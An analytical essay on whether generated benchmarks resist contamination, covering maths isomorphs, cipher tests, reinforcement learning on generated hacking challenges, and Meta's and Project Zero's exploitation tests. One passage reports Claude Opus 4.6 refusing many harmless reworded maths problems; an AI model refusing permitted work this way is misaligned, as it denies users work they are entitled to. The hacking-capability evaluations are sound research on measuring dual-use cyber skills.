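*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a new test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with irrelevant clauses were not public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. The models' scores fell about as much as in the 2024 paper. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and judged only 117 irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses gave last month's price next to the current one. On those 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance.

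The 2024 paper also tested GPT-4o, so newer models can't fully explain the improvement. However, filtering out nearly 90% of the questions may have removed difficult clauses as well as ambiguous ones. When Opus 4.6 did the checking, 36% of the clauses passed instead of 12%, but the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. In a hacking challenge, the equivalent risk is a decoy that a sensible solver would have good reason to investigate.

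### Competition problems

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test based on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. The researchers rewrote 2,060 of the problems as programs that produce new versions of the question and answer. They kept the programs secret and published one set of generated questions for each of three months. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved the original and all three new versions. They called the resulting percentage fall in the score the "reasoning gap" and found gaps of 58% to 80%.

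GPT-4 had the smallest gap. It solved 1,299 of the original problems but got credit for only 541. The researchers couldn't vary 239 of those 541, so these had no new versions. Of the other 1,060 originals GPT-4 solved, it solved all three new versions of only 302.

The scoring rule exaggerates the effect of unreliability. If a model has a 75% chance of solving any version of a problem, old or new, it will solve all three new versions of only 42% of the problems whose originals it solved, a gap of 58% without any memorization. With one new version, this model's gap would be 25%, and it would grow as the researchers added more. The gap they measured was close to its final size with only one new version, so unreliability can't be the main explanation.

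Changes in difficulty could help explain the gaps between scores on the original and varied questions. One original question asks for the chance that two spinners, labeled with numbers from 1 to 9, give a two-digit even product. The program can label the spinners with numbers up to about 100,000 and require products of up to ten digits. It can also add extra numbers to the first spinner, although the text still describes four sections. GPT-4 gave up on all three new versions, and Srivastava and colleagues inferred that its correct answer to the original had been spurious. But GPT-4 could also have failed because the new questions were harder and sometimes contradictory. The researchers also used prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and they expected better prompts to reduce the gaps.

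Later benchmarks have applied the method to contest problems. *VAR-MATH* (2025) covers 100 problems from American contests, 86 of which could be turned into templates, producing 439 new questions. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) has new versions of 100 of its 522 university-level problems and interprets a sharp fall in accuracy on them as evidence of memorization. That conclusion requires the new versions to be as hard as the originals, and the examples from GSM8K and MATH show how easily a new version can differ in difficulty.

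*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) argues for writing entirely new questions in the style of GSM8K, because even a perfect set of isomorphs covers little of the subject. For example, changing the numbers in a question about phone bills only produces more questions about phone bills.

### Results for newer models

Some researchers avoid the problem of larger numbers by changing only the text of a question and not its mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered problems from the AIME, a contest for strong high school students, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or mixing the words of two problems together. The prompt always explained how to recover the original text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 still performed well under most of the changes. The average accuracy of open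 models, whose weights anyone can download, fell by up to 54%.

Golikov and colleagues say that their changes keep the difficulty constant. The mathematics is the same, but the model has to decode the text first, and running out of tokens counted as a failure. Their second experiment suggests that such extra work can lower scores. They gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models did worse on it than when it was the only problem.

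Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the altered problems. A refusal lowers the score for a reason other than recall, difficulty or noise. Refusals could easily affect hacking tests too, because a new version of a challenge might look more like a request for help with a real attack.

Rewording a problem normally has a much smaller effect. In *MathConstruct* (2025), nearly every model scored about the same on olympiad problems and on reworded versions of them. Only o1-mini did significantly worse on the reworded problems, by 4.0 points with a margin of error of 3.6, and this drop was not significant after the researchers corrected for having tested 12 models. With 12 independent tests, there would be a 46% chance of at least one such result even if rewording had no effect.

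Accuracy can drop more on individual problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives an example in which the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 70% to 20% after an expert rewrote the problem using mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions, without changing the answer. Such a rewrite may well make a problem harder.

Some of the largest drops in accuracy may be due to chance. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) labels a model's success on a problem "spurious" if the model always solves the original but its accuracy falls by at least 25 points on any of seven kinds of rewrite. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving every version and makes ten attempts at each. If it solves the original all ten times, there is still a 40% chance that it will solve at least one of the seven rewrites seven times or fewer, and its success will be labeled spurious.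 More attempts per version would reduce this risk.

### A benchmark of letter-shift ciphers

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) proposes four criteria for a test that stays useful after models have seen it. The test should measure specific abilities. It should keep changing, so that earlier exposure gives no advantage. New questions should require the same abilities and be equally hard. They should also take very little effort to make.

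Their example is the letter-shift cipher, which PicoCTF also used. They used 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words, with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Models were told the shift and had to encode or decode each text. Most of the models failed almost completely. The exception was GPT-4o, which the researchers tested in December 2024 without tools. The table shows how often GPT-4o got the whole text right when the prompt let it explain its steps.

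| Task | Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding | English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu attribute GPT-4o's better results with a shift of 3 to contamination, because that shift is more common on the internet than 6 or 9. The encoding results support this explanation. With English words, GPT-4o encoded 64% of the texts correctly at a shift of 3 and none at 6 or 9. A shift of 3 didn't help with nonsense words, as it should have if it were simply easier. GPT-4o had probably seen many common words already encoded with that shift.

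Another possible explanation for the decoding results is that English texts are easier to decode than nonsense at every shift, even for a model that has never seen them. A solver who has worked out most of an English word can guess the rest, which is impossible with nonsense. Musawi and Lu assume that the two kinds of text are equally hard.

If they are right about contamination, their benchmark also fails their second criterion, because exposure to one shift gave GPT-4o an advantage. Only 25 shifts are useful, so a developer could train a model on all of them.

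### Measuring fidelity and resistance

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, measured separately whether a changed question still tests the same thing and whether having seen the original helps. They gave each strategy for changing a benchmark two scores:

fidelity = share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result (right or wrong) before and after the change

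resistance = share of changed questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the originals

Suppose a benchmark has five questions, and an uncontaminated model gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right. On the changed versions, it gets 1, 2 and 4 right. Its accuracy is still 60%, but the results for questions 3 and 4 are different, so fidelity is 0.6. The researchers then train the model on the original questions, and it gets changed questions 1, 2, 3 and 4 right. One of the five results is different, so resistance is 0.8.

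Sun and colleagues tested 20 strategies on five benchmarks, including GSM8K. They chose ten open models that had passed three checks for contamination, then contaminated them on purpose. In the mild version, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 other examples and trained the model once on the mixture. In the intensive version, they trained the model three times on the benchmark alone. The table shows some of the average results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

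| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Spelling errors | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question about how concepts relate | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Small edits kept fidelity high but hardly improved resistance, presumably because the models still recognized the questions. Larger changes improved resistance but often altered what the question asked. For example, one original question asks at what age people can vote, and the combined changes added "in the United States", which made the original answer wrong. None of the 16 strategies meant to preserve a question's meaning significantly improved resistance on every benchmark. The other four strategies used a language model to write new questions from the old ones.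 They had much better resistance on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but their fidelity was only between 0.66 and 0.77.

Low fidelity doesn't always mean that a question has become easier or harder, because an unreliable model can also lower the fidelity of a good template. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of two true isomorphs, independently, it will get the same result on both only 68% of the time.

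The study did not include templates that change the numbers and the answer, which might do better than strategies that preserve a question's meaning. Those strategies also preserve the answer, so a model that has memorized it can still use it, just as it could reuse the flag in Evolve-CTF. Sun and colleagues also measured resistance only to training on the original questions, but a developer could instead train a model on other instances from the same generator.

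Their design can separate the effect of memorization from the effect of changed difficulty. Suppose an uncontaminated model scores 70% on the originals and 64% on new versions, and after training on the originals it scores 90% and 66%. The contaminated model's score falls by 24 points. About 6 of those points come from harder questions, since the uncontaminated model also lost 6, and the other 18 come from memorization. With 100 questions, each of the four scores would have a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the split would be rough. Outside researchers can't do this with a commercial model that may already be contaminated, because they have no clean copy to compare it with.

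## Whether a model can learn the template instead of the skill

If a developer trains a model on thousands of instances from a test's generator, the test instances will still be new to the model, but it may have learned a solution that works only for that template. This is a realistic risk because an endless supply of automatically graded challenges is useful for training as well as testing.

### Exposure to instances, templates and methods

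Instance exposure means having seen a particular instance, such as the one from PicoCTF's letter-shift generator whose flag is "maple".

A model has template exposure if it has seen the generator's code, or enough of its output to infer the pattern. Every message from this generator begins with "thesecretpassphraseis", so the first encrypted letter always stands for "t" and reveals the shift. If it is "w", the shift is 3. This shortcut works on every instance the generator can produce, but it fails on a message that starts with a different letter.

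Method exposure means that a model has read how to solve a given kind of problem. For example, a tutorial on letter-shift ciphers might recommend trying every shift until English appears, which works on any English message encrypted this way.

A new seed protects only against the model having seen the exact instance before. Keeping the template secret also protects against the model having learned the template, at least until many instances are public. Testers can't stop a model from learning the standard attacks, because textbooks and write-ups teach them.

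### Training a model on generated cryptography challenges

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, built a challenge generator called Random-Crypto and trained a model on its output. Random-Crypto covers 50 types of challenge, from letter-shift ciphers and Morse code to badly chosen keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. For each challenge, the program picks a type, chooses details such as the key at random and encrypts a random flag. A language model then adds a backstory of at most 30 words. The researchers generated 5,000 challenges for training and used another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing.

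The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned high rewards. Training ran for about 250 rounds. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of four challenges. The training method, GRPO, compared the eight attempts at a challenge and reinforced the better ones. The model could run Python code up to four times per attempt. It earned 1 point for the correct flag, 0.3 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a correctly formatted request to run code and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer.

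One training run included hints, one had none, and a third dropped them about halfway through. The table shows pass@8, the share of challenges solved at least once in eight attempts, on Random-Crypto and two outside tests. The outside tests are a set of 120 picoCTF challenges and AICrypto, a set of 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography.

| Training | Random-Crypto | picoCTF | AICrypto |
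|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| With hints | 90% | 18% | 4% |
| Without hints | 88% | 8% | 3% |
| Hints in the first half only | 90% | 18% | 19% |

The 50 test challenges are of the same types as the training challenges, so the Random-Crypto scores can't show whether the model learned anything beyond those types. For some types, the model had probably seen the same settings in training too. A letter-shift cipher, for example, has only 25 useful shifts, while the training set has 100 challenges of each type if it is spread evenly.

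The run without hints is the best evidence that such gains may not carry over. It raised the Random-Crypto score by 78 percentage points but the picoCTF score by only one. The other two runs produced almost the same Random-Crypto score but gained 11 points on picoCTF. A tester who saw only the Random-Crypto scores couldn't have told which models had also improved on picoCTF. With only one run of each kind, though, some of the difference could be due to chance.

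The picoCTF test probably understates how much the other two runs helped. Of its 120 challenges, 95 required working with files the model couldn't handle well, such as images and compiled programs. Solving all of the other 25 and none of those 95 would have given a score of 21%, not far above the 18% the model reached.

The AICrypto scores are harder to interpret. The questions have four to eight options. If only one is correct, random guessing would get 66% to 90% of the questions right at least once in eight attempts. All four scores are far lower, so the models probably had trouble giving answers in the right form. The rise to 19% may therefore have little to do with cryptography.

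Some of the gain on Random-Crypto also came from better use of the tools. Before training, the model often wrote code that could have found the flag, but then made up an answer instead of waiting for the result. An earlier version of the paper reports that the share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56% during training, and the share of correctly formatted answers from about 40% to nearly 80%. These habits are useful in any test with a similar harness, but they probably don't explain all of the picoCTF gains, because the run without hints rewarded the same habits and hardly improved the picoCTF score.

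Muzsai and colleagues conclude that the model acquired transferable problem-solving skills. The results support some transfer, but much less than the rise from 10% to 90% might suggest. The model also hadn't mastered the types of challenge it was trained on. After training with hints, it solved only 14% of the test challenges in at least five of eight attempts.

### How far training on generated tasks carries over

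In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) studied an earlier version of this problem with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap. In another experiment, agents practiced the same levels in the same order and became competent at the first several. When the researchers chose the levels at random, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

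The figure of 10,000 may not apply to language models, which already know a great deal before this kind of training. But Procgen shows how an agent can learn a template from its instances. An agent may memorize a few hundred practice levels, but with thousands it learns to play any level of that game, without ever seeing the generator's code. The experiments tested each agent only on the game it had practiced, so they can't show whether its skill would help in a different one.

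In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between tasks, using a library of more than 100 generators for puzzles, mathematics and similar problems. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on several tasks from one domain and tested it on another task from the same domain. Its scores rose by 2.0 to 11.7 percentage points in the five domains they tried.

Some gains from one domain to another were larger. Training on algorithm problems raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. But training on algebra or games lowered its score on a set of visual pattern puzzles by about 2 points. The researchers also trained models on generated mathematics and tested them on human-written questions. Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B's rose by only 1.1 points. On GSM8K, both models gained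 half a point, which could easily be chance.

Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early rise in training rewards to the models learning the required answer format. Better formatting could also raise a model's scores on unrelated tasks by making correct answers easier for the grading program to recognize. Comparing the model with one trained only on formatting would show how much of the improvement on those tasks comes from better reasoning.

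Transfer also seems to depend on the variety of tasks. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) set aside 50 of its 400 task generators for testing, and models trained on more of the remaining generators did consistently better on those 50. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training on combinations of 50 basic tasks worked about as well as training on 300 separate tasks. A model can learn more from generated tasks than how to solve their templates. After training on logic puzzles alone, a model in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) solved 36% of hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16%.

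In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with hacking-style challenges. Their generator hides a flag in a Linux system using one of 155 techniques, such as storing it in a file's metadata. They held out 15 techniques and trained Qwen3-8B on challenges that used the rest. They also trained a second copy this way, but first trained it on 492 successful attempts by another model to teach it the expected format.

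| Model | Held-out techniques | Human-written picoCTF challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.6% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 27.6% | 32% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 43.6% | 23% |

The model with the best score on the held-out techniques made no overall gain on picoCTF. Testing on held-out families is stricter than testing on new instances of familiar ones, but these families come from one generator and share a base system, a flag format and a general style of hiding things. The 492 examples also came from attempts at the same library of challenges, so any that used a held-out technique would have inflated the 43.6%. The picoCTF results are imprecise too, because each model was trained only once and a nine-point difference on 100 challenges could be chance.

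### Near-duplicates of test questions

A model can also learn a family without anyone planning it, because its training data may contain problems very similar to those in a test. Developers usually remove exact copies of test questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, since paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions may remain.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates". These are training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model what it needs to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single standard filtering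 method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test and compared its scores on the two halves. The training examples included solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows results for MBPP and for MuSR, a reasoning test based on stories. Each has a separate test in a similar area as a control.

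| Test | Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Rewritten versions | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP | No extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Rewritten versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both the questions it had seen and those it hadn't, so comparing the two would have found no contamination. Its score on the control hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", because the improvement extends to new questions from the same test but not to related tests. However, the model's control score was close to random guessing, so the control may have been too hard to show an improvement.

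MBPP is an exception to the pattern, because training on rewritten versions of it raised the control score by nearly 12 points. This suggests the model learned something useful beyond MBPP. On a third test, made up of logic puzzles, training on rewritten versions barely helped, and one kind of rewrite made the model worse.

Much smaller amounts of duplicated material also had an effect. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 training examples with rewritten MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the test. This matched their estimate of how often near-duplicates of a given MBPP question occur in real training data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than copies trained without the duplicates. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the copy trained without duplicates got worse.

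These experiments didn't include hacking challenges, but instances from one template are near-duplicates by design. If a generator's output gets into a model's training data, testers can't assume that a new seed removes the advantage the model gained from it.

### How much a write-up helps

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, compared how often models solved hacking challenges with and without a write-up of the method in the prompt. CTF-Dojo contains 658 challenges from past contests. The researchers collected 8,361 write-ups, matched some of them to 150 of the challenges and removed the flags.

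Qwen3-14B's solve rate rose from 12.9% to 21.1%, a relative increase of 64% and the largest reported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, a relative increase of 28%. These rates include the 508 challenges for which the models had no write-up. Qwen3-14B solved about 54 more challenges overall. If the write-ups accounted for all 54, they raised its solve rate on the 150 challenges that had one by about 36 percentage points.

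A model that read a write-up during training would probably benefit less than one that has it in the prompt, because it may not remember the details. But a shared method works on every instance of a template, as PicoCTF's organizers noted.

Zhuo and colleagues also found that training on successful attempts can make a model better at solving challenges written by other people. They trained Qwen3-32B on 486 successful attempts at 274 challenges, after removing challenges that also appeared in the tests. Its average solve rate on InterCode, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench rose from 20.3% to 31.9%. The training challenges came from many contests, so a shortcut for one template can't explain the rise, although contests often reuse the same ideas.

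### Telling a shortcut from a skill

A test isn't necessarily flawed because a model can learn a general method for solving it, since that method may be the ability the test is supposed to measure. A model that practices on generated RSA challenges until it can break any badly chosen key of a certain kind can also break such keys on real systems. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their own work, which is that developers could try to include every common task in training, and the resulting models might be useful even if they generalize poorly. They reply that people reporting test results should then say openly that the usual separation between training and test questions no longer holds.

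The objection is convincing when the score is meant to measure only the skills that the model practiced. A model that scores 90% on Random-Crypto after training can solve its 50 types of challenge at least some of the time. But testers often use a few dozen types as a sample of a much larger field. If a developer trains a model on those types, they no longer represent the field, and the score will overestimate the model's ability in the rest of it, even if everything the model learned is a real skill.

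Testers can help distinguish a shortcut from a skill by changing details that only the shortcut depends on. If the letter-shift messages began with a different phrase, a model that relied on the first letter being "t" would fail, while a model that tried every shift would still succeed. Testers also need challenge families that were not in the training data, and challenges by other authors that require the same skills. Training a model on unrelated tasks in the same harness would show how much of the improvement comes from better use of the tools.

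Outsiders usually can't tell which challenge families a commercial model has practiced. They can follow the advice of Spiesberger and colleagues to report results on a control test from the same field, chosen so that models score well above chance on it. If a new model does much better on the generated test but not on the control, it may have learned the templates. A real improvement could produce the same gap if the control is too easy or too different to show it, so this evidence is only suggestive.

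### Which generators are public

The code for Procgen, Reasoning Gym, RLVE's 400 generators and Random-Crypto is public. The website for the last of these, *Random-Crypto* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025), also links to its 5,000 training challenges and 50 test challenges. A developer could train a model on all of them, deliberately or by collecting them along with other web pages.

Bradway and colleagues withheld the scripts that hide and recover flags in unix-ctf because others could use them to train hacking agents, but they published the names of all 155 techniques and six worked examples, which expose some of the methods. Even when the code stays secret, as with Srivastava and colleagues' mathematics programs, a model may be able to learn the pattern if enough of the generated questions become public. The Procgen agents learned the pattern in their games from thousands of generated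 levels.

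## What a score on generated exploitation tests means

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on a set of generated hacking challenges when Meta tested it, and 1.00 when Google researchers did. The model still scored close to zero when the Google researchers repeated Meta's procedure, so memorization can't explain the difference.

### Meta's generated programs

Much of Meta's test suite *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) measures how safely models behave, for example whether they agree to help with cyberattacks. One part measures whether they can exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. A generator produced these programs at random so that models couldn't pass by remembering them. It also produced an input that triggers each program's flaw, which guaranteed that the challenge had a solution.

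| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| String conditions | Find a text that meets all of a program's conditions | Share of conditions met |
| Database injection | Write input that changes a value in the program's database | 0 or 1 |
| Buffer overflow | Write input that spills over in memory and changes a nearby number to an allowed value | 0.5 for changing the number, 1 for an allowed value |
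| Other memory flaws | Trigger one of several kinds of memory error | 0 or 1 |

The last category also included some handwritten programs.

For the string tests, the generator picks a hidden text, computes facts about it, such as its length and number of vowels, and writes a program that checks for them. PicoCTF's organizers had rejected a similar prototype because its instances might not be equally difficult. Bhatt and colleagues gave every model the same challenges, so no model got an easier set. They didn't report how much scores would change with a newly generated set.

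Partial credit makes scores on the string tests hard to interpret. One published example has 20 conditions, and ordinary text meets many of them, such as containing a vowel or not being a palindrome. Someone could write "Password1" without reading the program, yet it meets 14 of the conditions and scores 0.7 under the program's scoring rule.

Models that were good at programming in general did best, but none did well. Most scored 0 on every database test (GPT-4 scored 20%), and most also scored 0 on the buffer overflow tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defense in their present state. They said that although the tests were abstract, solving them reliably would indicate a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities.

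Meta then published the challenges and the code that produced them, so any model trained later could have seen both.

### Project Zero's retest

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) repeated two of the four kinds of test, those on buffer overflows and those on other memory flaws. They worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software, and thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. Meta gave the model a whole program and required it to reply with only its answer, in a fixed format. The model couldn't write out its reasoning, use code to do a calculation, or run the program to check its answer.

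Glazunov and Brand built a harness called Naptime, which lets a model browse the source code, run Python scripts and use a debugger to pause the program and inspect its memory. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and Naptime automatically checked whether it succeeded. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores. For the memory flaws, every row after the first uses a more sensitive way of detecting crashes.

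| Conditions | Buffer overflow | Memory flaws, as generated | Memory flaws, after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, with better crash detection | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, best of 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the harness had the largest effect. It raised the score for a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71, while allowing 20 attempts without it raised the score only to 0.20. Glazunov and Brand report an improvement of up to 20 times over Meta's results, but that figure compares single attempts without tools to the best of many attempts with them. When both had 20 attempts, the score was five times higher with the harness.

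Without the Naptime harness, all the gains from repeated attempts came from half-credit answers, which only needed an input whose length fell within a range of four bytes. The GPT models' answers varied more than those of Google's Gemini models, so they were more likely to hit this range at some point. This mostly explains why GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 after 20 attempts without Naptime, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.02. With Naptime, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.99.

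Meta's test conditions also hid a large difference between models. In Meta's results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.02 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.05. With Naptime and a single attempt, they scored 0.04 and 0.71. A test on which every model scores near zero can't show which one is better, even if its challenges are randomly generated.

Some models were also missing information. Meta's and Naptime's prompts both left out that the solver had to exploit a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Wan found that VAST's workflow layer was also much easier for models that had information about which steps it required.

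The experiment can't show which part of Naptime helped most, because the harness gave models tools, feedback and room to reason all at once. Removing one at a time would have been a useful test.

### A fault in the generator

The memory tests count an answer as correct if it makes the program crash. But a program can misuse memory without crashing, so the original scoring could miss correct answers. Glazunov and Brand added a tool that stops a program when it detects such misuse. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, although the model's task hadn't changed.

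They then noticed that many of the generated programs had a much easier solution than the intended one. These programs included a small helper function with a safety check that stopped the program on certain harmless input, and the scoring counted this as a crash. When they removed the check and repeated the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

The repaired tests show the other effects more clearly. Better crash detection added 14 points to a starting score of 0.12. From there, Naptime with a single attempt added 6 points, as did 20 attempts without Naptime. Naptime with 20 attempts added 29, probably because a model that can test its ideas gains more from trying several of them. These figures are specific to this model and these tests. With a single attempt at the repaired tests, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it, but with 20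 attempts it did much better with Naptime.

The fault also helped some models more than others.

| Model | As generated | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.47 |

All these scores are for 20 attempts with Naptime. Before the repair, GPT-4 Turbo was 16 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Afterward it was 3 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. Giving every model the same instances makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't help if one model is better at finding an unintended shortcut.

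Meta's generator produced a working solution for each random program, which proves that the intended route exists but doesn't rule out an easier one, such as the unencrypted message in picoCTF. VAST's checks for skipped steps can catch some easier routes, but designers can only check for shortcuts they think of, so somebody also has to read successful attempts.

Faults in generated tests are at least easy to repair. The same helper function appeared in many programs, so Glazunov and Brand could remove the problem from all of them and publish both sets of results.

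Neither set shows the most these models could do. When Glazunov and Brand allowed 32 steps instead of 16, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the unrepaired tests rose from 0.60 to 0.76.

The retest undermined Meta's interpretation of the low scores, because GPT-4 Turbo could do much more than they suggested. It also cast doubt on Meta's interpretation of high scores. GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score on one kind of test, but Glazunov and Brand still thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Meta's condition for a breakthrough was success across all the tests, though, and GPT-4 Turbo still failed almost half of the tests on the other memory flaws.

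Meta's researchers kept the tests but described them more cautiously. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, published in July 2024, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues called the programs "toy sized" and listed the absence of tools as a limitation. They reported that Llama 3 405B, a new Meta model, scored about 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo but was not a breakthrough. They acknowledged Naptime's results and planned to explore tools later. Their comparison used a single prompt, so it can't show how the two models would have ranked with a good harness.

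### What the tests leave out

A construct is an ability that can't be measured directly, such as hacking skill, and construct validity is how well a test measures it. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity, 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and less than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately.

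Two of their recommendations apply directly to Meta's tests. They advise developers to find out how much a required answer format affects scores, for example by testing separately whether models can follow the format and by allowing retries. They also recommend checking the quality of every task, especially in large or automatically generated sets. The first check could have shown that Meta's fixed format was lowering models' scores, and the second might have uncovered the faulty helper function.

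A harder problem is content validity, or whether a test covers all the important parts of an ability. Glazunov and Brand point out that an isolated challenge always contains a bug and the solver always knows how to send input to it. In a large system, much of the work is finding the right places to look and understanding what an attacker could control. They compare solving such a challenge to one step in a manual code review, when a researcher who already suspects a component runs an automatic bug-finding tool on it.

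A generator could make a flaw harder to find by hiding it in more code. LAVA does this by inserting bugs into real programs, although players learned to recognize them. But a larger program doesn't add the surprise that Burket and colleagues considered typical of good advanced challenges. A generator plants the kinds of flaw its designer has thought of, and a solver who has seen enough instances knows which kinds to expect. A model could excel at finding these flaws and still miss one that arises from an unusual interaction between two features.

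Generated tests can also be harder than real attacks. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most CTF challenges because criminals want easy money. Old, well-known flaws are often enough. If so, a model that fails difficult challenges may still be useful to a criminal, so a low score is weak evidence that it is harmless.

Comparing different tests is another way to study validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard criteria. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less well with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Bhatt and colleagues found that good programming models did best on the exploitation tests. This finding is ambiguous by these criteria. Exploiting software requires programming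 skill, so some agreement is a good sign, but the same result would appear if the tests measured programming and little else.

### Results on realistic networks

Cyber ranges cover more of what an attacker does. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the model's first version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6. The later version also completed a simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

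Those ranges had a weak path built in for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results on a range without one. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models started on a machine with network access but no account in the company's system, and had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network.

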